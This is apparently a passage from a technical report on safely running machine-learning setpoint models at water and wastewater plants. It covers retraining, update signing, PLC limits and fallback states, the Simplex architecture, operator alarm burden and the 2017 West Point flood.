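A model update starts with choosing the retraining data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes two options, a sliding window of recent data and the full history. Neither suits the aeration tank well, because a 90-day window in August contains no winter data and the full history includes years with the old diffusers. It would be better to keep at least one example of every season and remove or mark data from before major equipment changes. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) points out that small datasets need particular care because new data carry more weight in retraining.

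Engineers compare the new version of the model with the old one on data that neither was trained on, separately for each kind of condition. Suppose storms make up 5% of the hours. The old version has an average error of 0.8 mg/L in dry weather and 1.2 mg/L in storms, and the new one has 0.7 mg/L in dry weather and 2.0 mg/L in storms. The overall error falls from 0.82 to about 0.77 mg/L, even though the storm error rises by two thirds.

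If the comparison is satisfactory, a named person who understands the process should have the authority to approve or refuse the update. That person needs to know what changed, including any changes to the software that prepares the model's inputs, because switching a flow input from litres per second to cubic metres per hour can do more damage than new weights.

Staff should install the new version during a period of steady load, with the tank switched to its fallback control. They should keep the old version on the edge computer. If the old version would now write 1.9 mg/L and the new one 1.1 mg/L, someone should explain the difference before the new version takes over.

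The next step is to observe the new model version in operation. Software companies often send a small share of their traffic to a new version first, which they call a canary release. A plant with several parallel tanks can similarly run the new version on one tank. With a single tank, the new version can run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control. Two quiet weeks in June won't show how the new version handles a winter storm, so heightened monitoring should continue through the first difficult season.

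If the new version performs badly, staff roll back to the old one. They need to restore its settings and input software along with its weights, and CISA advises owners to maintain a known good state for this kind of recovery. Rollback does not reverse harm to the treatment process. The bacteria that remove ammonium grow slowly, so a plant that has lost many of them may need weeks to recover. If the old version was replaced because of drift, it may also be unsuitable, and the plant would then have to stay on conventional control.

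The evidence for staged trials is mixed. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system that retrained only after detecting drift, receiving enough true values and confirming that the current model had got worse; otherwise it alerted a person. Every new version had to pass a two-stage trial. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams, probably because useful updates arrived sooner. But that score weighted all wrong predictions equally. At a treatment plant, one bad version can lead to river pollution, so the trial is usually worth the delay.

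### Automatic retraining on bad data

An automatic system may retrain its model on a fixed schedule or whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. Suppose the ammonium analyser suddenly reads 1 mg/L too low. The forecast errors rise and set off the alarm, which triggers retraining on the false readings. The new model predicts those readings well, so the errors fall and the alarm clears while the effluent is still over its target. Sadeghian and colleagues note that a detector that tracks only the error rate can fail to distinguish corrupted data from real drift, and that adapting to corrupted data is a mistake. A laboratory check before retraining would catch the analyser error.

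Retraining a model on data shaped by its own control actions can also introduce errors. If the model correctly predicts a heavy load every morning and raises the oxygen setpoint in time, the records show low ammonium on mornings with a heavy load. A retrained version that doesn't take the setpoint into account may predict that ammonium will stay low on those mornings without extra air.

The range of conditions in the training data can also shrink. If the model holds the setpoint between 1.1 and 1.3 mg/L for a year, data from that year won't show how the tank responds at 2.0 mg/L. The utility should record which controller chose each setpoint and keep older data that cover a wider range. Engineers can also schedule small setpoint changes during safe periods to measure the response directly. The utility can reasonably automate retraining for a model that writes setpoints, but a person should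 decide whether to install each new version.

### The edge computer as a path into the plant

An edge computer that writes to a PLC and also connects to its vendor links the internet to the plant's controls. An intruder who takes over the vendor's account or the edge computer may gain the same permissions as the model. If the edge computer can rewrite the PLC's program, the intruder may be able to as well.

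Attackers look for links between office networks and plant systems. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a security company that helped to investigate, reports that the attacker tried to get through a gateway between the office network and the plant systems. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence of a breach of the operational systems. The gateway was a conventional data platform, but an edge computer connected to both networks would be a similar target.

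CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing access to the OT network. A firewall can allow only connections that start inside the plant, but the vendor's server can still send commands or files in its replies. A data diode, hardware that transmits in only one direction, removes that return path. A diode suits a model that runs on site, because its setpoints don't have to come back from a data centre.

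The utility can download updates to a separate server, check them there and have a technician install them during a planned visit. If the vendor needs remote access for a repair, staff can open it through the utility's existing secure entry point and close it when the session ends.

A digital signature lets the edge computer check an update before installing it. The vendor signs the file with a secret key, and the edge computer uses a matching public key to confirm that the file came from the holder of the secret key and has not changed since. The signature should cover the model weights, input software and settings. A valid signature doesn't show that the model works, and it offers no protection if someone steals the secret key. The edge computer should refuse older signed versions unless an authorised person has started a rollback, because they may contain security flaws that the vendor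 has since fixed.

Each model version needs a record of its training data, software components, test results, approver and installation date. CISA advises owners to ask vendors for a list of the software components in their products, and to require vendors to disclose any finding that their AI can give improper advice. It also recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the log also records the model version with each setpoint, staff who receive a vendor's notice can identify the setpoints that the faulty version wrote.

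## Limits on the model's commands and automatic fallback

A faulty analyser, a change in the plant or a bad update can cause the model to write a wrong setpoint. The effect on the equipment depends on the checks between the edge computer and the blowers. Most of what engineers know about such checks comes from conventional automation and from research on aircraft, robots and laboratory rigs. The figures for the aeration tank below are worked examples, not plant results.

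### Six layers between an inference and a blower

| Layer | What it does in the running example | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Validity check | Rejects a command that is expired, out of order or not a number | PLC |
| Upper and lower limits | Keep the oxygen setpoint between 0.8 and 2.5 mg/L | PLC |
| Rate limit | Lets the setpoint move by at most 0.2 mg/L per 10 minutes | PLC |
| Conventional loop | Adjusts the blowers to hold the setpoint | PLC |
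| Interlock | Stops an overheated blower, or starts a standby blower if oxygen stays very low | PLC or wiring |
| Separate safety system, where fitted | Shuts off a dangerous supply, such as chlorine gas after a leak | Its own sensors, controller and valves |

All six have to keep working if the edge computer stops or sends harmful values. The edge computer can run its own copy of the first three checks, but a crash or an intruder could disable that copy along with the model. The edge computer should also be allowed to write only its setpoint and heartbeat to the PLC, because the limits offer little protection if it can change them.

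Separation from the control system matters most for the last layer, the safety system. A safety system with its own hardware can stay simple even as the control software grows more complicated. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* disputes the common view that dividing software into modules reduces complexity.

When a value is out of range, the PLC can either move it to the nearest limit or reject it. Moving it can hide a fault, because a broken model that always outputs 0.1 mg/L would look like a working model that steadily outputs 0.8 mg/L. In the running example, the edge software already keeps its output between 0.8 and 2.5 mg/L, so any value outside that range means something has failed, and the PLC should reject it.

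Direct-control mode has no conventional loop, so protection depends more on the other layers. The PLC can set a minimum blower speed, but the right minimum changes with the load, so a low-oxygen interlock is essential.

### A wrong setpoint inside every limit

To apply the rate limit, the PLC moves the setpoint steadily by 0.02 mg/L a minute. If the model's command suddenly drops from 2.0 to 0.8 mg/L, the setpoint takes an hour to follow. Over that hour the bacteria remove about 8% less ammonium than they would at 2.0 mg/L, and 20% less once the oxygen reaches 0.8 mg/L.

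The same limit would delay a necessary increase by an hour. Because too little air does more harm than too much, the PLC can allow faster increases than decreases. At 0.6 mg/L per 10 minutes, the setpoint would rise from 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L in 20 minutes.

But a rate limit only delays the effect of a bad command. Suppose the model keeps the dissolved oxygen setpoint at 0.8 mg/L when the tank needs 2.0 mg/L. Its commands are recent and in range, and its heartbeat is regular. If the load stays constant and the bacteria normally remove 2.5 mg/L of ammonium an hour, the rough process model used earlier predicts that ammonium would reach 2.9 mg/L after three hours and 3.5 mg/L after six. It would eventually approach 5 mg/L, compared with a target of 2 mg/L.

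To catch this, the PLC has to check the result as well as the command. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI system performs too poorly. A threshold of 3 mg/L on the ammonium reading would end the model's control after about three and a half hours. If the analyser read 1 mg/L too low, the true value would have to reach 4 mg/L first, which would take nearly ten hours.

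A tighter design keeps the model within 0.5 mg/L of the setpoint that the conventional controller would choose. If the conventional controller would choose 2.0 mg/L, the model cannot go below 1.5 mg/L, and ammonium would settle at about 2.4 mg/L instead of 5 mg/L. This limit reduces the energy the model can save, and the plant still depends on the conventional controller choosing the right setpoint.

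### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a general design for using a controller that nobody can fully verify. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, partly for factories where people were afraid to change working control software. In one of their scenarios, a line manager rejects an improved process because the last change to the PLC code stopped production.

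A complex controller normally runs the plant, with a simpler, trusted controller on standby. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the plant. The two controllers can produce different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements. In a water plant, the model would be the complex controller, and the PLC would hold both the trusted conventional controller and the decision module.

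Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into three classes. In operational states the plant operates correctly, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between the two. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

According to Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the decision module only needs to check that the plant would still be within its stability margin after a command, not that the command is correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

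The trusted controller must be simple. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise the paper's argument that reliability depends more on a simple, reliable core than on diverse components. A second machine-learning model from another vendor is therefore a poor substitute for a plain control loop.

The early demonstrations were in other fields. Sha's team balanced an inverted pendulum while visitors inserted bugs into the control software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied Simplex to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors.

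### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of plant states from which the trusted controller can always keep the plant safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that meets two conditions:

if s ∈ R, then f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

Here *s* is the state of the plant, β(s) is the trusted controller's command, *f* gives the next state and U is the set of unsafe states. The first condition means that the plant stays in R once the trusted controller takes over. The second means that R contains no unsafe state. For a rover whose trusted controller only brakes, R contains the states in which the braking distance, v²/(2a), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

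A similar calculation works for a sewage basin, such as the smaller of the two drainage basins in eastern China, which holds 291 m³. Suppose water arrives at 0.5 m³ per second and the pumps can remove more than that, but take 60 seconds to start. The basin then gains 30 m³ before the trusted controller can stop the rise. If the PLC checks the level every 60 seconds, another 30 m³ can arrive between checks. The PLC therefore has to take over from the model while at least 60 m³ is free, by the time the basin is about 79% full. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking the region in this way, by a margin based on the fastest rate of change and the time step, as a common technique.

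The technique fails for ammonium because the delays are too long. Suppose ammonium must never exceed 3 mg/L and can rise by up to 1 mg/L in 10 minutes. The analyser's result can be 661 seconds old, so the PLC would have to take over with a margin of 1.1 mg/L, at 1.9 mg/L. That is below the plant's normal target of 2 mg/L, so the model would hardly ever be in control. The true margin is even larger, because the conventional controller may need hours to bring ammonium down.

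The unmeasured state of the bacteria is an even harder problem. Both Sha and colleagues and Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the plant's state, but no ordinary online sensor measures how active the ammonium-removing bacteria are. Just after a toxic discharge, ammonium and oxygen may both still read 2 mg/L. The conventional controller can hold that level if the bacteria are healthy, but not if they are as weak as in the earlier discharge example, even at the highest oxygen setpoint. The same readings can therefore occur whether or not the plant is recoverable.

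A detailed process model could help, but such models are hard to build. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) notes that slow processes make experiments long, many measurements are expensive or available only offline, and old data may not match the present plant. *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) reports that experts from the public utility spent months trying to model the process at a small water-treatment testbed in Singapore by hand and failed. Even with a model, most methods for designing safe controllers require computation that grows quickly with the number of variables, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026).

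Equipment faults can also change the region. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the plant has departed from its model and switches controllers if the difference is too large. It still assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, which is a poor assumption for a wastewater plant. Engineers can often calculate a useful region for levels, but for biological treatment they will probably have to rely on cautious thresholds without a proof.

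### Safety filters and constrained learning

A safety filter checks each command and changes only the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes only when a command would immediately take the system out of its safe set. Predictive filters use a process model to find the smallest change that keeps the system safe. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yin, Lu and colleagues instead learn the filter's parameters, so they don't need an accurate process model. They report better safety and less intervention than a conventional predictive filter, but only in numerical tests.

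Water researchers have tried parts of this approach. Simethy's team built a decision layer for aeration that rejects plans it predicts to be unsafe, but the layer only advises operators and doesn't switch controllers. The Modena controller's nitrogen penalties discourage bad actions but can't rule them out.

In Singapore, Wang, Sun and colleagues used two long plant logs to learn simple probability models of whether sensor values would stay within their operating ranges. They report that they "verified" most of the safety properties, and they put the word in quotation marks because the evidence is statistical. Engineers could use these models to monitor the testbed live, but the study did not use them to limit a learned controller.

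A model trained behind a filter that replaces its bad commands may not learn to avoid them. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, the trusted controller replaced each unrecoverable command, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner was penalised for its own bad command. Across 1,000 test starts, the controllers trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command every time, while the penalised controllers never did. A treatment plant should therefore record both the setpoint the model requested and the one the PLC applied, because a model retrained only on the applied values may never learn which of its requests were bad.

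### Heartbeats and a four-state switch

The aeration PLC can combine these checks in a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state only under fixed conditions.

| State | Oxygen setpoint in use | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The model's, after all limits | A missed heartbeat or rejected command leads to suspect. Ammonium above 3 mg/L in two samples leads to fallback. |
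| Suspect | The last accepted setpoint | A heartbeat and a valid command lead back to normal. Three missed heartbeats, two rejected commands in a row, an expired command or high ammonium leads to fallback. |
| Fallback | The conventional controller's | An hour of good heartbeats, valid commands and ammonium below 2.2 mg/L, followed by an operator's approval, leads to return. |
| Return | Moves towards the model's value at the rate limit | The setpoint reaching the model's value leads to normal. Any failed check leads to fallback. |

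The edge computer sends a heartbeat by adding one to a counter in the PLC every 60 seconds. If it crashes between the 02:00 and 02:01 heartbeats, the PLC enters the suspect state at 02:01 and fallback at 02:03. Fallback therefore begins two to three minutes after the crash.

Waiting for three missed heartbeats prevents needless switching. If the network randomly lost one heartbeat in a thousand, falling back after a single miss would cause about 1.4 false fallbacks a day. Three random losses in a row would occur about once in 1,900 years. Real losses come in clusters, for example when a network switch restarts, so three in a row would occur more often than that.

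A three-minute delay hardly matters for ammonium, but the 291 m³ basin could gain 90 m³ in that time, nearly a third of its volume. A pump station would need a faster heartbeat or an independent level switch to start the pumps.

A heartbeat can also continue after the model has failed if a separate program on the edge computer sends it. That program should check that the model completed its last scheduled inference before sending the heartbeat. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) describe a hardware watchdog that restarts a computer when critical software stops. The computer reloads clean software from read-only storage, and a base controller is designed to keep the system safe through the restarts. An edge computer can restart in the same way while the PLC runs the blowers, but it should then go through the return state before the model regains control.

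### Choosing a safe fallback

CISA calls for failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. A plant can do this in several ways.

Holding the last setpoint is suitable for a few minutes because it avoids an unnecessary change, but it becomes risky over several hours as the load changes.

In the example, a fixed setpoint of 2.0 mg/L needs no ammonium reading and suits ordinary loads, but it wastes power at night and may still be too low in a heavy storm. Falling back to a stored daily schedule could reduce the waste. Some aircraft safety systems described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) use a similar fallback, returning to the last safe path they calculated.

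Conventional feedback control from the ammonium analyser adapts to the load, so it is usually the best fallback if the model or edge computer has failed. But if a false analyser reading triggered the fallback, the conventional controller would act on the same reading, so the PLC should use the fixed setpoint instead.

An alarm calls in an operator, who has knowledge that isn't available to the PLC, but the plant needs a safe automatic response until someone arrives. The alarm should therefore be combined with one of the other fallback options.

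Stopping the equipment is safe only where the process can tolerate it. Sha and colleagues reserve the separate safety controller for systems that are not fail-safe, where a failure could cause damage. A fluoride feed can usually stop without immediate harm, but an overdose can poison people. Many chemical feeds also have to stop when the water stops. For example, a pump that adds 200 g of chlorine an hour to a flow of 100 m³ an hour gives a dose of 2 mg/L. If the water stops and the pump runs for another half hour, it adds 100 g of chlorine. Mixed into 5 m³ of still water, that gives 20 mg/L, ten times the intended dose.

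Stopping the chlorine feed while water still flows to customers is dangerous because the water goes out undisinfected. An interlock that stops the chlorine feed also has to stop the water or start a standby feed. A coagulant feed needs a similar interlock.

If the pumps stopped, sewage would keep arriving and the small basin would overflow within minutes. The fallback should therefore be to keep pumping, ideally under level switches wired directly to the pump starters. A pump that overheats or runs dry may still have to stop, and another should then start. Blowers can stop only briefly before the bacteria run short of oxygen.

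An unnecessary shutdown can also do harm. In the Singapore testbed, a predicted safety violation can trigger a shutdown that lasts until technicians have inspected the system, and restarting takes considerable time and resources. A very sensitive trip may therefore turn a small quality problem into a loss of supply.

### When the switch itself fails

Integral windup can give the fallback controller the wrong oxygen setpoint when it takes over. While the model is in charge, the conventional ammonium controller may keep adding up an error that it can't correct. Suppose ammonium stays 0.5 mg/L below the target for six hours, and each 1 mg/L of error lowers the controller's oxygen setpoint by 0.5 mg/L an hour. The controller's running sum falls by 1.5 mg/L, from 2.0 to 0.5 mg/L, so it takes over at the lower limit of 0.8 mg/L even if the tank then needs more air.

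The usual remedy is to make the standby controller track the setpoint in use. On every scan, the PLC sets the integral part of its output, *I*, to:

I = u − K<sub>p</sub> · e

Here *u* is the current setpoint, K<sub>p</sub> is the proportional constant and *e* is the ammonium error. The controller's output then equals *u*, so it starts without windup or a jump.

If the model's setpoint was the problem, tracking makes the fallback controller start from that bad value, in this case 0.8 mg/L. With ammonium 1 mg/L above its target, the integral term would need 2.4 hours to raise the setpoint to 2.0 mg/L. It would be better to make 2.0 mg/L the new starting value and let the PLC move there at the faster upward rate limit, which would take 20 minutes.

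An immediate jump would cause other problems. With the blower tuning used at the start of the report, a step from 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L creates an error of 1.2 mg/L, and the proportional term alone comes to 120% of full speed. Several blowers might start at once, and in a supply network a similar jump in pump speed could cause a pressure surge. Sha and colleagues avoid such jumps during upgrades by running the new controller in shadow mode and switching to it only after its output has settled.

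*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands to avoid a sudden transition. Blending is better suited to a working model than a failed one. If a failed model commands 0.8 mg/L and the other controller correctly commands 2.0 mg/L, an equal blend gives 1.4 mg/L, so the fault still affects the tank. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that blended designs are difficult to certify formally.

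If a PLC uses the same threshold to leave the learned controller and to return to it, ammonium hovering around 3 mg/L could make it switch controllers at every sample, up to 144 times a day. Phan and colleagues prevent this by making the conditions for returning stricter than those for leaving. In one version, they simulate the learned controller for a set time and return control to it only if it would not trigger another switch. In classic Simplex, the trusted controller keeps control permanently after a switch. A utility could follow that rule overnight and leave the plant in fallback until the day staff have found the cause.

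If an intermittent network repeatedly drops two heartbeats and delivers the next, the PLC never counts the three straight misses that trigger fallback, and the tank spends much of its time on a held setpoint. A second rule could trigger fallback after ten misses in any hour.

### Shared causes of failure

A fallback controller is of little use if the same event disables both it and the model. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable on 0.01% of days. If they also share a power supply with a 0.5% daily chance of failing, both are unavailable on about 0.5% of days, roughly fifty times as often. Power failures led to flooding at the Richmond and West Point plants in the United States, though neither incident was a failure of AI.

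The edge computer and the PLC may share a cabinet, so they need separate power supplies and fuses, and the PLC needs battery backup. The network between them can fail safely if the PLC's sensors and blowers don't depend on it. If the sensors and blowers are connected through the same network switch, one fault can stop the heartbeat and also cut the PLC off from the equipment it controls.

Software can also cause the model and its fallback to fail together. *S3A* (2012) describes System-Level Simplex, which puts the safety controller and the decision module on hardware separate from the complex controller. The paper cites Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed PLCs, as evidence that an attacker can compromise even a trusted controller. A wastewater PLC is similarly separate from the edge computer only if neither that computer nor its vendor's remote account can change the PLC program.

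Duplicate controllers don't protect against a bad shared sensor. Each stage of the Singapore testbed has two PLCs, and one takes over if the other fails. All the PLCs can read the sensors of other stages, so the controller for the first tank may start a pump based on the water level in the third. If that reading is wrong, both PLCs in the pair can make the same mistake. At a sewage pump station, a separate float switch that starts the pumps at high level would still work if the main level sensor failed.

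## Operators as supervisors and as the last fallback

A float switch can start a pump without an operator. If automatic protection fails, or a site has none, operators have to act, and they may have only minutes. Operators can have three jobs when a site uses a model: approving each recommendation, supervising the model while it is in control, and taking over after a failure. An operator who does one of these jobs well may be unable to do another.

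### Approving, supervising and taking over

| Job | Information | Authority | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each recommendation | Present and proposed setpoints, age and quality of the readings, reason for the change | Refuse without a manager's consent | A few minutes per decision | Judging what the tank needs without the model |
| Supervise a running model | Trends in ammonium and oxygen, and the setpoint that the conventional controller would choose | Switch to fallback at once | Regular attention through the whole shift | Noticing odd behaviour that triggers no alarm |
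| Take over after a failure | True positions of valves and pumps, what has failed, what still has power | Stop pumps, bypass treatment or cut the supply | Whatever the storage allows | Running the equipment by hand, perhaps without SCADA |

Approval uses a lot of staff time. The model in the running example produces a setpoint every 10 minutes, or 72 in a 12-hour shift. Checking them at two minutes each would take 2.4 hours. An operator with other work would probably start approving them without checking. The utility could instead require approval only when the setpoint would move more than 0.3 mg/L from the last approved value. Measuring from the approved value stops the model from reaching 0.8 mg/L in many small steps that nobody checks.

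An operator supervising the AI has to notice a bad setpoint even when it is within limits. An oxygen setpoint of 0.8 mg/L looks plausible by itself but suspicious beside a conventional controller's choice of 2.0 mg/L, so the screen should show both. CISA recommends building AI monitoring into the screens that operators already use. It also advises training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses. At an aeration tank, that could mean using a portable oxygen probe or testing a sample for ammonium.

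Operators also need permission to act on a suspicion. Switching the aeration tank to conventional control unnecessarily wastes some electricity, but waiting for a manager's approval may let ammonium into the river. It makes sense to let any operator on shift make the switch and to require approval only for returning control to the model.

Taking over is the hardest of the three jobs because the operator starts in the middle of a fault. The screens may be blank or still show old values, and the model may have left the equipment in an unusual state.

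### Time to act

For a tank that is filling, the time before it overflows is the free storage divided by the net inflow:

t = V<sub>free</sub> / (Q<sub>in</sub> − Q<sub>out</sub>)

A sewage pump station collects sewage for its pumps in a chamber called the wet well. If the well has 50 m³ free and sewage arrives 600 m³ an hour faster than it leaves, the well overflows in 5 minutes. For a draining tank, the operator divides the stored water by the net outflow. A drinking-water tank that holds 500 m³ and loses 250 m³ an hour runs dry in 2 hours.

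These times are only useful when compared with how long a person takes to respond. Suppose the alarm at an unattended site takes 1 minute to reach the duty operator, who takes 4 minutes to answer it, 40 minutes to drive there and 15 minutes to find the fault and start a pump. After this hour, the operator is in time for the drinking-water tank, but the wet well has been overflowing for 55 minutes and has spilled 550 m³. The well would need 600 m³ of free storage, twelve times what it has, for the operator to prevent that spill.

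The drinking-water tank may also give the operator less than 2 hours. If the utility has to keep 300 m³ for firefighting, only 200 m³ is usable, and the operator has 48 minutes.

Even an operator on site could easily reach the wet well too late. If the alarm sounds when only 20 m³ remains free, the operator has 2 minutes before the well is full. A storm that doubles the excess inflow cuts that to 1 minute.

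People usually take longer to respond at night, but the storage is the same. *Richmond Water Crisis Root Cause Analysis* (2025), an investigation by the engineering firm SEH for the Virginia Department of Health, reports that Richmond's water plant usually had eight operators by day and three at night. Maintenance staff worked only the day shift and were otherwise on call. A utility should calculate the time to act separately for nights and weekends. If staff take longer to respond than the storage lasts, they can limit the damage but can't serve as the fallback.

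Biological treatment usually allows more time. In the running example, an operator on site has hours to respond to a setpoint stuck at 0.8 mg/L but first has to notice the problem.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a fault detector checks a pump every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. It catches 99% of real faults and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of healthy checks. These figures are less good than they sound because real faults are rare. The pump has one every 100 days, so only one check in 9,600 occurs during a fault.

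Over those 100 days the detector produces about 96 false alarms, or roughly one a day, and 0.99 real ones on average. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

0.99 / (0.99 + 95.99) ≈ 1%

An operator who has dismissed 50 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and may dismiss it even if it is real. CISA therefore advises owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

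One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent and a real fault lasted for at least two checks, there would be about one false double alarm and one real one in 100 days, so about half of the double alarms would be real. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because whatever causes one false alarm, such as a loose sensor, often causes the next. Waiting also adds a 15-minute delay, which is acceptable for a worn bearing but far too long for the wet well.

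Published guidance deals mainly with the number of alarms. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, treats an average of under one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2, a US standard, uses a similar benchmark of about 150 a day and describes more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a flood. By these measures, one detector with one false alarm a day is no burden. A hundred such detectors would use up about two thirds of the daily allowance, and 99% of their alarms would be false. A utility therefore needs to track how many of a detector's alarms are real, as well as how many alarms each operator receives.

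An unreliable detector can still be useful. If checking an alarm takes 10 minutes, finding one real fault takes about 16 hours of work spread over 100 days. That is worthwhile if the fault would destroy a large pump. The utility should send such alerts to maintenance staff as a daily task, so that the alerts don't distract operators from alarms that need an immediate response.

### Bainbridge's argument and later experiments

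In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to using people as a fallback. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including rare emergencies, to the operator. The operator gets little practice at running the plant but has to take over when conditions are worst. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, and that people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.

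She also argued that operators need time to learn what the process is doing. Some operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who is called when a model fails and has 5 minutes to act does not have that time. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the aeration loop did when the ammonium analyser read too low.

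Experiments support much of this argument, although few of them tested working plant operators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a reliable but imperfect automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also often followed wrong advice from the aid that their instruments contradicted. Psychologists call both kinds of error automation bias. Students in a short experiment have little training and nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in a control room.

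Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied the problem in simulated process control in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults, and the team recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not everything. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that utilities could benefit from including wrong recommendations in training.

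The evidence on skill loss is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automated display. A treatment plant operator might likewise remember how to open a valve but be slow to work out which valve to open. In a simulated wastewater plant, Kluge and Frank found that refresher sessions helped people retain a start-up procedure (*Counteracting skill decay*, 2014).

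The main reply to Bainbridge is that automation also prevents errors and frees operators for other work. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This suggests that, in a water plant's advisory mode, a recommended setpoint may weaken the operator's own judgement, whereas an ammonium forecast still leaves the operator to choose the setpoint.

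Whether the benefits of automation outweigh the losses depends on how often it fails and how much time the operator then has to respond. Relying on automation is much safer when the system has hours of storage rather than minutes.

### When explanations help

An explanation could help an operator spot a bad recommendation, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by having people use AI advice to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

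Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies with 731 participants who solved mazes with AI help, explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check than to work out. Tasks involving mazes and reviews are very different from running a treatment plant, but the difference between the two results makes sense.

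In the running example, an operator can check the explanation "inflow has fallen by 30% since 01:00" against the flow meter in seconds. A chart of how much each of 30 inputs contributed to the setpoint is much harder to check and may only look authoritative. Simethy and colleagues' decision layer shows the operator which change in aeration or inflow caused a plan to fail its check, which is closer to the first kind of explanation. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. A utility shouldn't count an explanation as a safeguard until its own operators have used it to catch planted errors.

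### West Point, February 2017

The failures at West Point and Richmond involved power supplies, conventional automation and maintenance, and machine learning caused neither. They are relevant because a plant that uses a model would depend on the same pumps, valves, alarms and people if the model failed.

The West Point plant in Seattle treats a mixture of sewage and stormwater. *West Point Flood Investigation Findings Report* (Kelly, 2017) gives the engineering firm CH2M's preliminary findings. King County Council's *Independent Assessment of the West Point Treatment Plant* (2017) summarises a later review by another firm, AECOM. During a storm on 9 February, the plant was receiving a very high flow, and three of its four effluent pumps were running at full speed to push treated water out to sea.

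| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:12 a.m. | Electrical switchgear failed. One running pump stopped, and the hydraulic system for all four pumps' discharge valves lost power. |
| 2:14 | The other two running pumps stopped because of high vibration. Operators put the raw sewage pumps, which bring sewage into the plant, under manual control. |
| 2:15 | A float switch correctly detected high water at the effluent pumps and closed the gates leading out of the primary tanks. |
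| 2:25 | The primary tanks overflowed. Their own float switches had failed to stop the raw sewage pumps. |
| 3:03 to 3:04 | Operators stopped the raw sewage pumps by hand. Upstream float switches then opened the emergency bypass to Puget Sound. |
| 3:05 | The flooding stopped. |

The gates worked as designed, but once they closed, the incoming sewage could not leave the primary tanks. Preventing a flood then depended on the floats in those tanks. The floats used hardwired relays, had battery backup and worked independently of the plant's control system, as engineers recommend for a pump station. Kelly reports that the floats' support rods had bent, apparently making the floats rub against the pipes around them and stick. Independent wiring is therefore not enough unless someone also checks that the floats can still move.

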